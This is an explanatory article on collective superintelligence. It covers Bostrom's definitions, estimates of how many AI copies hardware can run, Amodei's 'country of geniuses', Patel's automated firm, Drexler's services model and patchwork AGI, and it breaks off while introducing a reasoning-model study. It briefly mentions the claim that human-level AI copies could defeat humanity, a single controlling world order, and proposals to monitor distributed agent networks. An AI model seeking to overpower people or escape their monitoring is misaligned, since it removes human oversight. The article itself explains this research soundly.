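# Collective superintelligence from many coordinated human-level AI systems

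## What collective superintelligence means

A collective superintelligence is a system of many minds that together far outperform any person and any existing human organization, although no single member needs to be much more capable than a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI researchers have since taken it up as a practical question. A company that trains one AI system about as capable as a person can run many copies of it, each working faster than a person thinks. Researchers disagree about whether enough of these copies, working together, would form a superintelligence, how dangerous the result would be, and whose goals it would serve.

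Earlier writers pictured a single machine. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might come to think better than people do. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the intellectual work of the cleverest person (reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, since that is also intellectual work, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Bostrom's general definition is less specific about what the intellect is made of, and includes any that greatly outperforms the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains" (quoted in Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The breadth matters because calculators and chess programs have beaten people in narrow domains for decades.

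### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom thought an intellect could be superintelligent through speed, quality or numbers. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A mind a thousand times as fast as a person's would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Bostrom remarked that the outside world would seem to move in slow motion to a very fast mind. Wilks, a computer scientist, objected that thinking faster does not speed up physical actions. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group that worked through Bostrom's book, he had already suggested that such a mind could partly cope by having a tiny body or by working in a virtual world.

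A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better. Bostrom compares the advantage it would have over people to the advantage people have over other animals, which cannot do some human intellectual work at all.

Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Firms, academic communities and countries are weaker versions of this. They solve problems that no member could solve alone by dividing them into parts that different people can work on at once and check separately. Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligence* gives the examples of a space shuttle, whose components different engineers build, and a hamburger franchise, whose staff run many restaurants side by side. The foundation also counts existing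 firms and countries as collective superintelligences, but by Bostrom's definition they are only collective intelligences, because a collective superintelligence would have to vastly outperform every existing collective, including humankind as a whole.

"Now" needs a fixed date, or the bar would rise with every improvement in how people organize themselves. Bostrom set it at the early twenty-first century, and he allowed that humanity today might look nearly superintelligent by Pleistocene standards. One participant in the reading group found it strange that the same word marks a higher level of capability for a group than for a single mind, and asked whether large organizations are already superintelligent by the ordinary standard. The complaint about the vocabulary is fair, but the higher bar keeps the question about AI worth asking. If an ordinary large company counted, a well-run company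 of human-level AI systems would count too.

On Bostrom's account, a collective improves when it gains more minds or organizes its existing ones better, and it does best on work that splits into parts its members can do in parallel. *Superintelligence 5* gives an example of work that doesn't split. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. Collectives also spend effort on communication among their members, and they can be slow for their size. A shop chain stops a thief no faster than the employee by the door does, because the chain worked out its procedures and incentives months or years earlier.

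Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence differ in their "direct reach", his term for the tasks each can do well by itself. Speed superintelligence suits long chains of steps that must be done in order, collective superintelligence suits work that can be split into parts, and quality superintelligence suits problems that human-level thinking could not solve in practice. He held that all three have the same "indirect reach", since any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. So a vast collective of human-level AI researchers might fail to solve a problem but design a single better mind that could.

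If that claim is true, a large collective of ordinary minds would be important even if some critics are right that a better mind beats any number of lesser ones. Wilks doubts the claim. He points out that processors have become much faster and that speed alone has not improved AI, which advanced through better theories and algorithms and through greater capacity. But his evidence concerns machines that calculate, and Bostrom's claim concerns minds that do research. A faster or larger research community might invent things, which faster arithmetic does not do. The claim is weakest in the phrase "in time", which could mean a month or a century.

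### An Earth with a million times the people

Bostrom illustrated what a larger population alone might achieve by imagining MegaEarth, a planet with our communication and coordination technology and a million times our population. He reasoned that if a scientist of the caliber of Newton or Einstein appears at least once for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once, along with far more people of slightly lesser talent. It would develop new ideas and technologies rapidly, and Bostrom considered such a civilization a collective superintelligence.

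The arithmetic is correct. The world had about 7 billion people when he wrote, a million times that is 7 quadrillion, and one Newton per 10 billion people gives 700,000. At the same rate, the real Earth would have 0.7 of a Newton at any moment. The rate is a guess, and perhaps a low one, since Newton and Einstein both lived when the world had far fewer than 7 billion people.

The step from geniuses to discoveries is less certain. Phil Goetz, who took part in the reading group's discussion, noted that Europe had under 200 million people in 1700 and that far larger populations since then have not produced proportionally more scientists recognized as Newton's equals. From four lists of significant advances, he estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about the same factor, which would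 leave the total output of significant advances flat. He attributed this to limited attention, because the members of a field can together read only so many papers and most of what they write goes unnoticed.

Goetz had not put his data online, and a researcher who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, explained the pattern differently. The early graphene experiments were simple, and one of them won a Nobel prize, but each later one was harder because the easy ones had been done. The researcher thought it very doubtful that poor organization was the whole story, since science could then shrink to its size in 1700 and lose nothing. On either explanation, MegaEarth's 700,000 geniuses would achieve much less than 700,000 times what one genius achieves. They would quickly use up the easy problems, and they could not keep track of one another's work with only our journals and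 conferences. They might still achieve far more than we do.

### What digital minds add

A 2014 thought experiment about multiplying the Earth's population by a million now bears on real plans, because developers can multiply AI systems by buying more computers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists the advantages that digital minds have over biological ones and that grow with computing power. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer.

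First, AI systems can be copied exactly. An AI system is a program together with stored data, so its operator can duplicate everything it has learned and its memory of everything it has done. Once a company has one AI system that can do a job, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, without waiting for each one to train, as a country must with new surgeons. For a collective, running instances count as copies because they have the same learned parameters (the numbers that training sets), though they may have different instructions and gather different memories.

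Operators can also adjust a system's speed. More computing power can let it think faster or follow many lines of thought at once. They can slow a copy down, or pause it for any length of time and resume it exactly where it stopped. A collective could therefore grow for a week's work and shrink afterwards without losing anything its members had learned.

AI systems can also share experience more fully than people can. People share what they know through speech and writing, which compress it heavily and leave the listener to unpack it. AI systems can store the full stream of a copy's inputs and outputs and train other copies on it. Copies that are alike can also pool the raw learning signal, meaning the parameter adjustments that each copy's experience calls for. Genewein and colleagues caution that for tasks that involve making decisions, a record of somebody else's choices can be insufficient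 to learn from.

The number of AI systems could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues give what they call a conservative estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold every year. If the trends behind that estimate last for ten years, the cost will fall by a factor of about a million, and a buyer with a constant budget would reach MegaEarth's multiplier. They concede that more advanced systems may each need much more computing power, in which case the same money would buy fewer of them.

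### Where the bar stands

Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, though other writers have an expert in mind. They use "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaFold is not ASI, because it is superhuman only at predicting the structures of proteins. Collectives of many AI agents are one of four routes they discuss from AGI to ASI. The others are larger AGI systems, a change in the basic technique, and AI that improves AI. Several of these could happen together.

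The proposed bar for an ASI is to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less. A group that big is about the size of a specialized research field or a large corporation. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with unlimited technology they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

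Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work, and the AI system has one year to do better. If its copies were expert-level but thought at human speed, it would need at least 200,000 of them, and could succeed only if the work divided almost perfectly. With copies ten times as fast, 20,000 could follow the experts' plan step by step, although anything that has to happen in the physical world would take just as long as before. Median-level copies would also be less skilled than the experts, and adding more of them may not make up for that.

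Bostrom's standard seems higher than this one, because a system could outperform any single research field on any single problem without vastly outperforming humankind as a whole.

### How many minds, and how many owners

The question of whether superintelligence will be "one or many" can refer to the number of minds or to the number of owners and goals directing them, and the two can vary separately. In a centralized collective, one planner directs many AI systems for one purpose, as a company might do with a million copies of its model. In a decentralized collective, the AI systems have different makers, owners or tasks, and they coordinate through markets, shared protocols or norms. MegaEarth is decentralized because no one is in charge.

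Genewein and colleagues speculate about two kinds of advanced AI society. One is a "super-collective" of very many nearly uniform members that share knowledge continuously and cooperate to an extreme degree. They compare it to the Borg, the hive civilization in *Star Trek*. The other is a mixture of highly diverse specialists and generalists that organizes itself through market-like competition.

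The similarity of the members does not determine which kind of collective they form. Copies of one model can work for thousands of rival customers, each with its own instructions, and one owner can direct models from several makers. However, Bostrom expected duplication to help digital minds have well-aligned goals, which would make a centralized collective easier to hold together. Such a collective may or may not also be a group agent, meaning a group that it is useful to treat as having its own beliefs and goals.

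Wilks's lecture conflates the two questions. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably become a "singleton". Wilks took this to mean that there would be just one superintelligence, and asked why several should not cooperate and share. But Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and millions of copies cooperating under one plan would fit that description. Wilks's question is a good one to ask about a decentralized collective, whose members have different owners and would have to establish cooperation.

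A unified superintelligence, one system that acts as a single agent, is at the opposite end from MegaEarth, but the line between it and a centralized collective is blurry. Bostrom saw the difference as how integrated the system is. He asked whether the internet might become more than the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" and turn into something like a skull housing one emerging mind (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*). Genewein and colleagues note that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. They decline to say exactly where an individual ends and a collective begins, and they set a high bar for ASI partly to avoid having to draw that line.

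## The view that many fast copies of one model are enough

Once a developer has trained a large AI model, it can use the same computers to run many copies of it. Some people who build AI or write about it conclude that one developer could own something like a collective superintelligence soon after it has its first human-level system. The best-known picture of such a collective is the definition of "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay published in October 2024 by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats the definition in full to introduce a discussion of risks.

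### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, though it may have a different design or consist of several interacting models. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It would use all the tools available to a remote worker, including video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, more skillfully than the most capable people. It would complete jobs lasting days or weeks on its own, asking questions when necessary, as a good employee does. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

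At the end of his definition, Amodei says the computers that trained the model could run millions of instances of it, a number he matches to the size he expects computing clusters to reach by about 2027. Each instance would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it had to wait for slower software or the physical world. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate on one, as people do, and some groups might have extra training in particular kinds of work. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

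The speed range comes from how fast current systems handle text. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Counting AGIs*, Amodei noted that a model reads a page in a couple of seconds and writes one in about twenty. Bigger models run slower and newer chips run faster, and he thought the two effects had roughly canceled out so far. The range looks fair for reading and writing. People read about 238 words a minute and type about 52, according to *Counting AGIs*, so a 500-word page takes a person about two minutes to read and ten to type. The model reads it about 60 times as fast and writes it about 30 times as fast. Its advantage may be smaller in solving problems, because a model may need many more words than a person to reach the same answer.

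Amodei's geniuses are more than human-level AI, even if "human-level" means expert-level, because each is better than the top people in most fields and many times faster. In Bostrom's terms, a single copy would already have some of the advantages of speed and quality. So if the country of geniuses transformed science, that would not prove that a million merely competent copies could do the same.

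In his 2026 essay, Amodei asked readers to imagine that the country appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027 with, "say, 50 million people", and to look at it as the national security adviser of a major state would. Fortune (2026) described a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Amodei's version is stronger, since each of his inhabitants is much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He wrote that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, but he assumed that the country's inhabitants would take only ten cognitive actions for each one of ours.

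In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away but could also be considerably further off. He saw a "decent chance" of the short estimate and a very strong chance that powerful AI would come in the next few years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he strongly believed the country of geniuses would arrive within a year or two, omitting the hedge. Amodei said he had already given the one-to-two-year figure in 2024, so the early end of his forecast seems to have slipped by about a year.

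Later in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Amodei in the episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel introduced him as believing that the country of geniuses is "just a few years away". Amodei said that models had progressed from the level of a smart high school student to that of a college student, then to doctoral and professional work, and further still in programming, roughly on the schedule he expected. He has believed since 2017 that progress depends mostly on computing power, training time and the amount and breadth of data, and that clever new methods matter little, so his dates depend on the growth of inputs that companies can buy.

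### How many copies the hardware could run

Running one copy of a model takes far less computing than training it. During training, the developer's computers process trillions of tokens (the units of text, each about a short word, that a language model reads and writes) within a few months, adjusting the model's parameters as they go. A single copy writing ten tokens a second would need more than 3,000 years to write one trillion. The training hardware can therefore run a great many copies at once.

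The research institute Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications), making it the largest run the institute then knew of. If that run lasted 100 days, a common length, the hardware did about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If each token takes 2 trillion operations and a copy writes ten tokens a second, each copy uses 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, and the same hardware can run about 2.9 million copies.

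The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation each token takes. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At that rate, the hardware in the example would run 10 million to 58 million copies. But Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5 to 30 percent of their capacity when generating text. Training usually keeps them busier, so a developer might get several times fewer copies than simple division suggests.

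Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already done this division for GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. As *Counting AGIs* reconstructs it, he assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days and that running the model took a trillion operations per token, which gave 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second. He expected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. He reasoned that a model ten times the size, trained on ten times the text, takes a hundred times as much computing to train but only ten times as much to run. Each generation's training hardware can therefore run ten times as many copies of its model as the previous generation's could.

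Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed that better algorithms would keep the cost of running a model flat as it improved. He arrived at perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents", which would soon run at more than ten times human speed. *Counting AGIs* also gives a much lower estimate, between about 8,000 and 90,000, if the ratio of training cost to running cost stays where it was for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Much of that range depends on what counts as one worker. A person types about one token a second, while Davidson allows about thirteen for a person's thought, speech and writing together. Holden Karnofsky's argument that human-level AI systems could defeat humanity rests on a similar count.

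All these figures assume that the developer has only the hardware used for one training run, but large developers have more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's stock of chips grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Worldwide, the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones, according to an October 2026 report summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. *Counting AGIs* argues that the first developer of human-level AI probably could not use other people's chips quickly, since rivals would be competing for them and governments might restrict access. But a company that could turn rented chips directly into the work of skilled employees could outbid almost any other customer, and it would run more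 copies as existing contracts ran out.

The size of the first population matters most if AI stops improving for a while at about the human level. *Counting AGIs* calls this a "coldsnap" and suggests it could happen if progress reached a plateau, governments imposed a pause, or a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips. During a coldsnap, no more capable AI would overtake the collective, and the world would change roughly in proportion to the number of copies it could run.

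### What the copies are worth in labor

A million copies working at ten times human speed do as much thinking per hour as 10 million people. They can also work all 168 hours of the week, compared with 40 for a full-time employee, which multiplies the total by 4.2. Together they are equivalent to 42 million full-time workers, nearly a third of the 135 million in the United States in 2024.

An estimate can easily count speed twice, because the same hardware runs fewer copies when each copy is faster. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second, so the 2.9 million copies in the Grok 4 example, at ten tokens a second, think only slightly faster than a person. Together they are equivalent to about 15 million full-time workers. Running each copy ten times faster would take about ten times the computing, so the same hardware would support about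 350,000 copies at ten times human speed, or about 35,000 at a hundred times.

By this arithmetic, running as many copies as Amodei described would take bigger computers than the ones that trained Grok 4, and he expected bigger ones. *Counting AGIs* projects that the largest training run in 2027 will use about 3.9 × 10²⁷ operations. At 2 trillion operations per token, the hardware for that run could support about 2.7 million copies at ten times human speed. So "millions of instances" is plausible at the low end of his range of speeds, if a genius takes no more computation to run than the copies in the example. At a hundred times human speed, the same hardware could support only about 270,000 copies.

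A token from a model may also accomplish less than a token of human thought. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, which would match the output of about 80 million workers if a person thinks through 240,000 tokens in a working day. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, or about 30,000 tokens of thought, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. Adjusting for this lowers the total to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

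The same discount applies to the 42 million. If a copy uses 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person on the same job, a million copies at ten times human speed do the work of 1.3 to 13 million people. With an older method, which divides a developer's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's, Epoch AI estimated only about 100,000 workers.

Even the cautious estimates of the number of copies are large for one organization. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and the leading AI developers together employ perhaps 10,000 people. A developer that put a few million digital workers onto AI research could give the field far more labor than it has ever had. But the world's working population is hundreds of times larger than 7 million. On headcount alone, before considering which jobs they could do, the copies of 2025 fell well short of Bostrom's bar for a collective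 superintelligence, which is the performance of humankind as a whole.

The gap could close quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines the effects of more chips, better chips and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, so for each AI instance running today, there could be more instances than there are people. If all the growth went into running more copies that each needed as much computing power as today's, 7 million AI workers would grow to outnumber the human workforce in about three years at the same rate. In practice, some of the growth will go into training.

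### Patel's automated firm

Because Amodei's copies are so able, his argument doesn't show how much numbers alone would contribute. Patel (2025) addresses this directly in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He argues that people who expect human-level AI tend to imagine everyone having a very smart assistant, and that they overlook what AI systems could do as a group. The AI systems he describes can do basically anything a person can. Their advantages over people, he writes, "have nothing to do with raw IQ" and come from being digital. He calls the essay speculative and is 25 percent sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

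Patel's example is Google. The company can't hire a million engineers as good as Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its most admired, but it could make as many copies of an AI system with their skill and judgment as its computers could run. It would pay for the training once and spread the cost over every copy, so it could afford to give the system doctoral-level knowledge of every relevant field and close knowledge of all the company's software. It could also copy a team whose members work well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once. In this example, "human-level" means the level of the best people in a company, well above the median person whom Genewein and colleagues have in mind.

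Copying changes management even more. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. Copies of an AI version of him could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, set each product's strategy, review every code change and conduct every negotiation. Patel argues that this would remove the principal-agent problem, which owners and managers face when employees pursue their own ends or lack the judgment to see what matters.

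The copies would also merge what they learned. A central model, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would send out specialized copies and collect what each had learned from customers, engineers and markets, much as Tesla's driving software learns from the records of millions of drivers. It could brief every copy completely, because the copies could exchange internal representations directly without putting them into words. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that a society's inventiveness depends on how easily information spreads among its people, and on historical evidence that larger populations produce more ideas. An AI firm would have both a vast population and nearly perfect communication.

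Patel thinks such firms would also evolve. He takes up a question from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies are made of people and cannot copy their culture. A firm made of software could copy its culture, and the market would then select the best versions.

The argument about copying is the strongest part of the essay, since anyone who has a program can duplicate it. Merging is much less certain because it requires a way to combine the experience of millions of copies in one model without damaging what the model already knows. Patel describes several possible methods but doesn't show that any works at that scale. In a footnote, he gives a reason to still communicate in discrete tokens, because the limited channel forces the sender to compress information into insight. He also expects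 limits on the firm as a whole. Without the outside test of profit and loss, a very large firm's plans could drift away from reality, and its shareholders would know almost nothing compared with the AI systems running it.

Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar alone, which would buy millions of hours of planning and simulation. The same money would pay for an enormous number of additional workers, so his example implies that at some point deeper thought at the top is worth more than another million copies below. His firm is a centralized collective that is close to a unified superintelligence, and he writes that from outside it will look like a single intelligence.

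### When the copies would count as a superintelligence

Whether the firm of copies Patel describes would be a superintelligence depends on the standard used. Genewein and colleagues judge a system as a whole, so a million copies that together outperformed large groups of human experts across virtually all tasks would qualify even if no single copy did. They also think machine intelligence is unlikely to level off near the human level, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations".

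They also suggest that a system that matched human experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. No person is an expert in everything. A copy that was at once a chemist, a programmer and a patent lawyer could settle questions by itself that a human company would need three people and several meetings to settle. A collective of such copies would start with an advantage that doesn't depend on its size.

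Genewein and colleagues argue only that a crowd of human-level copies could qualify as a superintelligence. They consider it an open research question whether the obstacles are negligible or substantial. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of how AI might develop, predicts that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6 percent of its computing power. But each of those copies would already be superintelligent, so the forecast doesn't show what a million human-level copies would do.

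### What the case assumes

Counting copies as workers assumes that each copy can do a job unsupervised, which current models can't do reliably. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. One institute's tasks are a narrow sample, and Amodei and Patel are both describing future systems. But small failures matter more in longer projects. A copy that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time, and running a million copies multiplies the number of mistakes. Other copies can check the work, provided that they don't all overlook the same errors.

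The case also assumes that the work can be divided into enough separate tasks to occupy the equivalent of ten million people, and that someone can fit the results together. Amodei describes copies that collaborate "in the same way humans would", which suggests that they would face the coordination problems of a human organization, though they would work faster. Patel expects copies to share what they know almost perfectly, which would avoid most of those problems. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that even millions of virtual researchers might be limited by how well anyone can divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

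Finally, the figure of 42 million is based on the assumption that the millionth copy adds as much as the first. That is reasonable when each copy serves a different customer or fixes a different program. It is doubtful when all the copies work on the same hard problem, because copies with the same parameters may try the same ideas and give up at the same point. Amodei would give groups of copies different training, and Patel would give them different specialties and experience. Either measure would make the copies less alike, but neither essay shows by how much.

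## The view that superintelligence will be spread across many systems

Other writers expect superintelligence to consist of many systems that different people build for different purposes and that together can do far more than any one of them. The country of geniuses, by contrast, has one owner and one model. Eric Drexler, an engineer and early advocate of nanotechnology, described superintelligence in 2019 as a growing range of services. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents that individually lack it. In 2026 three members of another Google research team argued that intelligence has always belonged to groups. All three accounts describe decentralized collectives, but they differ on how capable the members must be, whether anyone designs the whole, and whether people belong to it.

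### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a mind with goals. He started from how organizations make and use AI. Researchers develop a system, it performs a task, and somebody uses the result. Translation, image recognition and web search were already services of this kind. He expected such services to expand until they covered nearly every task people can do, at least as well as people do them, and called the result "comprehensive AI services".

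Drexler's main example of a bounded service was translation, a task that ends once the system has produced the translated text. A translation system would improve if it knew more psychology, history and chemistry, because the texts refer to these things, and it could come to know them better than any person does. But if its developers optimized it for good translations at low cost, it would use its computation only on the text at hand. Drexler concluded that even superintelligent knowledge of the world need not lead a system to plan and act strategically in it.

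Drexler included the development of new services among the services themselves, because any fixed list would eventually lack one that someone wanted. If a hospital wanted a system to schedule its operating rooms and none existed, development services would interpret the request, ask about unclear points, propose designs, build and test one of them, and monitor and upgrade it in use. The hospital would get a new capability without any single system having to be able to learn everything. In his slides for a conference that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler said that "comprehensive" plays the role in CAIS that "general" plays in AGI.

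Drexler applied the same reasoning to I. J. Good's idea of machines that design better machines. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate AI research, since people do that too. By 2017 researchers were using automated search to find better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define what the programs searched through. Each automated step speeds up work on the next. The improvements accumulate in a shared stock of algorithms and tools, so AI can speed up its own development without any system rewriting itself. Drexler thought that a self-transforming agent would be strictly harder to build than a set of such services. He considered such agents possible but expected them to arrive in a world that already had superintelligent services, some of which could help contain them.

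The slides describe the model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and Drexler recommended it partly because he thought it safer. Mixing prediction with advice makes the forecast harder to judge. If companies build powerful unified agents anyway, Drexler may have been wrong about where the technology was heading, or the companies may have ignored good advice.

### The patchwork hypothesis

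Each of Drexler's services could be superhuman at its own job. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider networks of weaker systems. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and they think it may first appear as a network in which no single member meets that definition. They call this "patchwork AGI". Current models have uneven abilities, and one that reasons at doctoral level about a hard problem may make a basic mistake on an easy one. If different agents fail at different tasks, a network that sends each task to a suitable agent will have fewer gaps than any of its members.

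Their example is a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the work and asks Agent B, which can search, to collect market news and company filings. Agent C specializes in reading documents and extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyzes trends in the figures and market news. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. Together, the four agents can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

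The agents in this example are limited mostly by their access to tools. One general model with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter could do all four jobs, and products that combine these tools already exist. The orchestrator's job is also harder than it looks, because Agent A has to know what a financial report needs, notice when C has extracted the wrong number, and reconcile the news with the trends. An agent that can do this for any task already has much of the general ability that the network is supposed to supply.

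Tomašev and colleagues also make an economic argument, which doesn't depend on what any single model can do. The most capable models are too expensive for the great majority of tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialized agents and for software that routes work among them. Developers also build scaffolding, the programs that give a model tools and lead it through a sequence of steps. This adds to the specialization, because scaffolding that suits one field may hurt performance in others. Even if the best models became much cheaper, specialized agents might still be slightly cheaper.

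That last step is weak when prices fall fast. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance has fallen about five- to thirteenfold a year since 2023. If prices fall tenfold a year, a task that costs a dollar today will cost a cent in two years. A specialist that is 80 percent cheaper saves its buyer 80 cents now but only 0.8 cents in two years, which may not justify the effort of finding and connecting it. A company that runs the task a billion times would still save about $8 million. So specialists should survive in high-volume routine work, while general agents take the occasional and unfamiliar tasks, which a network would need to handle to count as general.

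The agents in the network also need a way to find and use one another. Tomašev and colleagues point to two published standards, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models with outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025 for messages between agents. They suggest that the spread of such standards may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents' own skills. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse. If the cost falls to almost nothing, adoption could grow faster than the safeguards they propose. A better orchestrator could also make a network much more capable overnight without any change to its members. If agents can buy skills from one another, the network may have no orchestrator.

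Superintelligence spread across many systems might go unnoticed, because a network that forms on its own has no release date before which a company could test it, as it can test a single model. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive domains. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups manage and how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability. They could also map which agents interact and look for stable clusters that exchange a great deal of information, which Tomašev and colleagues call "intelligence cores". If general ability accumulates gradually, its rate of growth would be more informative than whether it had passed any threshold.

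Much of this depends on the words "wide enough", for which the paper gives no figure. Without that condition, any four agents that write a financial report would qualify. Comparing the group with its individual members would also be difficult, because somebody would have to test thousands of agents separately, and their owners might not allow it. The comparison would become misleading as the members improved. A network of agents that could each do almost anything alone would pass few tests of this kind, although it would be far more capable than a patchwork of specialists.

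Individual models have improved quickly. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models then failed at software tasks longer than three hours. In May 2026, METR, a research organization that measures this ability, reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed half of its tasks at a length of at least 16 hours. These results cover only software, but the faster single models fill their own gaps, the less time a patchwork of models has to reach general ability first.

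Even if the patchwork comes first, it would only match what people routinely do. To become a collective superintelligence, it would have to keep becoming more capable as it grew. Tomašev and colleagues think that collective intelligence may increase with the number of agents and the density of their interactions, given enough computing power, but they don't measure this relationship. Their network can also include people. If agents set the objectives and hire human experts only for narrow tasks or physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would call the system patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense".

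### Intelligence as a social achievement

In the third account, people are full members. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the picture of a single enormous mind that improves itself. They think it is unclear what "human-level" means, because human intelligence is already collective. They argue that earlier "intelligence explosions" came from new ways of living and working together. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over periods longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and in that respect the system was more intelligent than he was.

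They expect AI to extend this sequence. Language models learn from the written record of human social life, and people now work with them in changing combinations: one person directing many agents, one AI system serving many people, or many people working with many AI systems. Agents can also copy themselves, divide a task among the copies and combine the results. They imagine eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. Intelligence would then grow the way a city does, and they warn that policies meant to prevent a single runaway mind may target a technology that never exists.

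The history supports a weaker conclusion. The primate example fits badly with the claim that no earlier explosion was an upgrade to individual minds. It rests on the social brain hypothesis, which holds that life in larger groups favored larger brains. Later growth did come mainly from organization, but people had no other option, because nobody could enlarge a scribe's brain or merge two scribes into one. AI developers can train a larger model, or train one model on everything that many copies have learned, so they may not face the same constraint.

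### Debates inside one model

Evans and colleagues have more direct evidence from a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary chat models. Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before answering. The chat models include DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model, which come from the same base models as the two reasoning models. All the models worked on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects.

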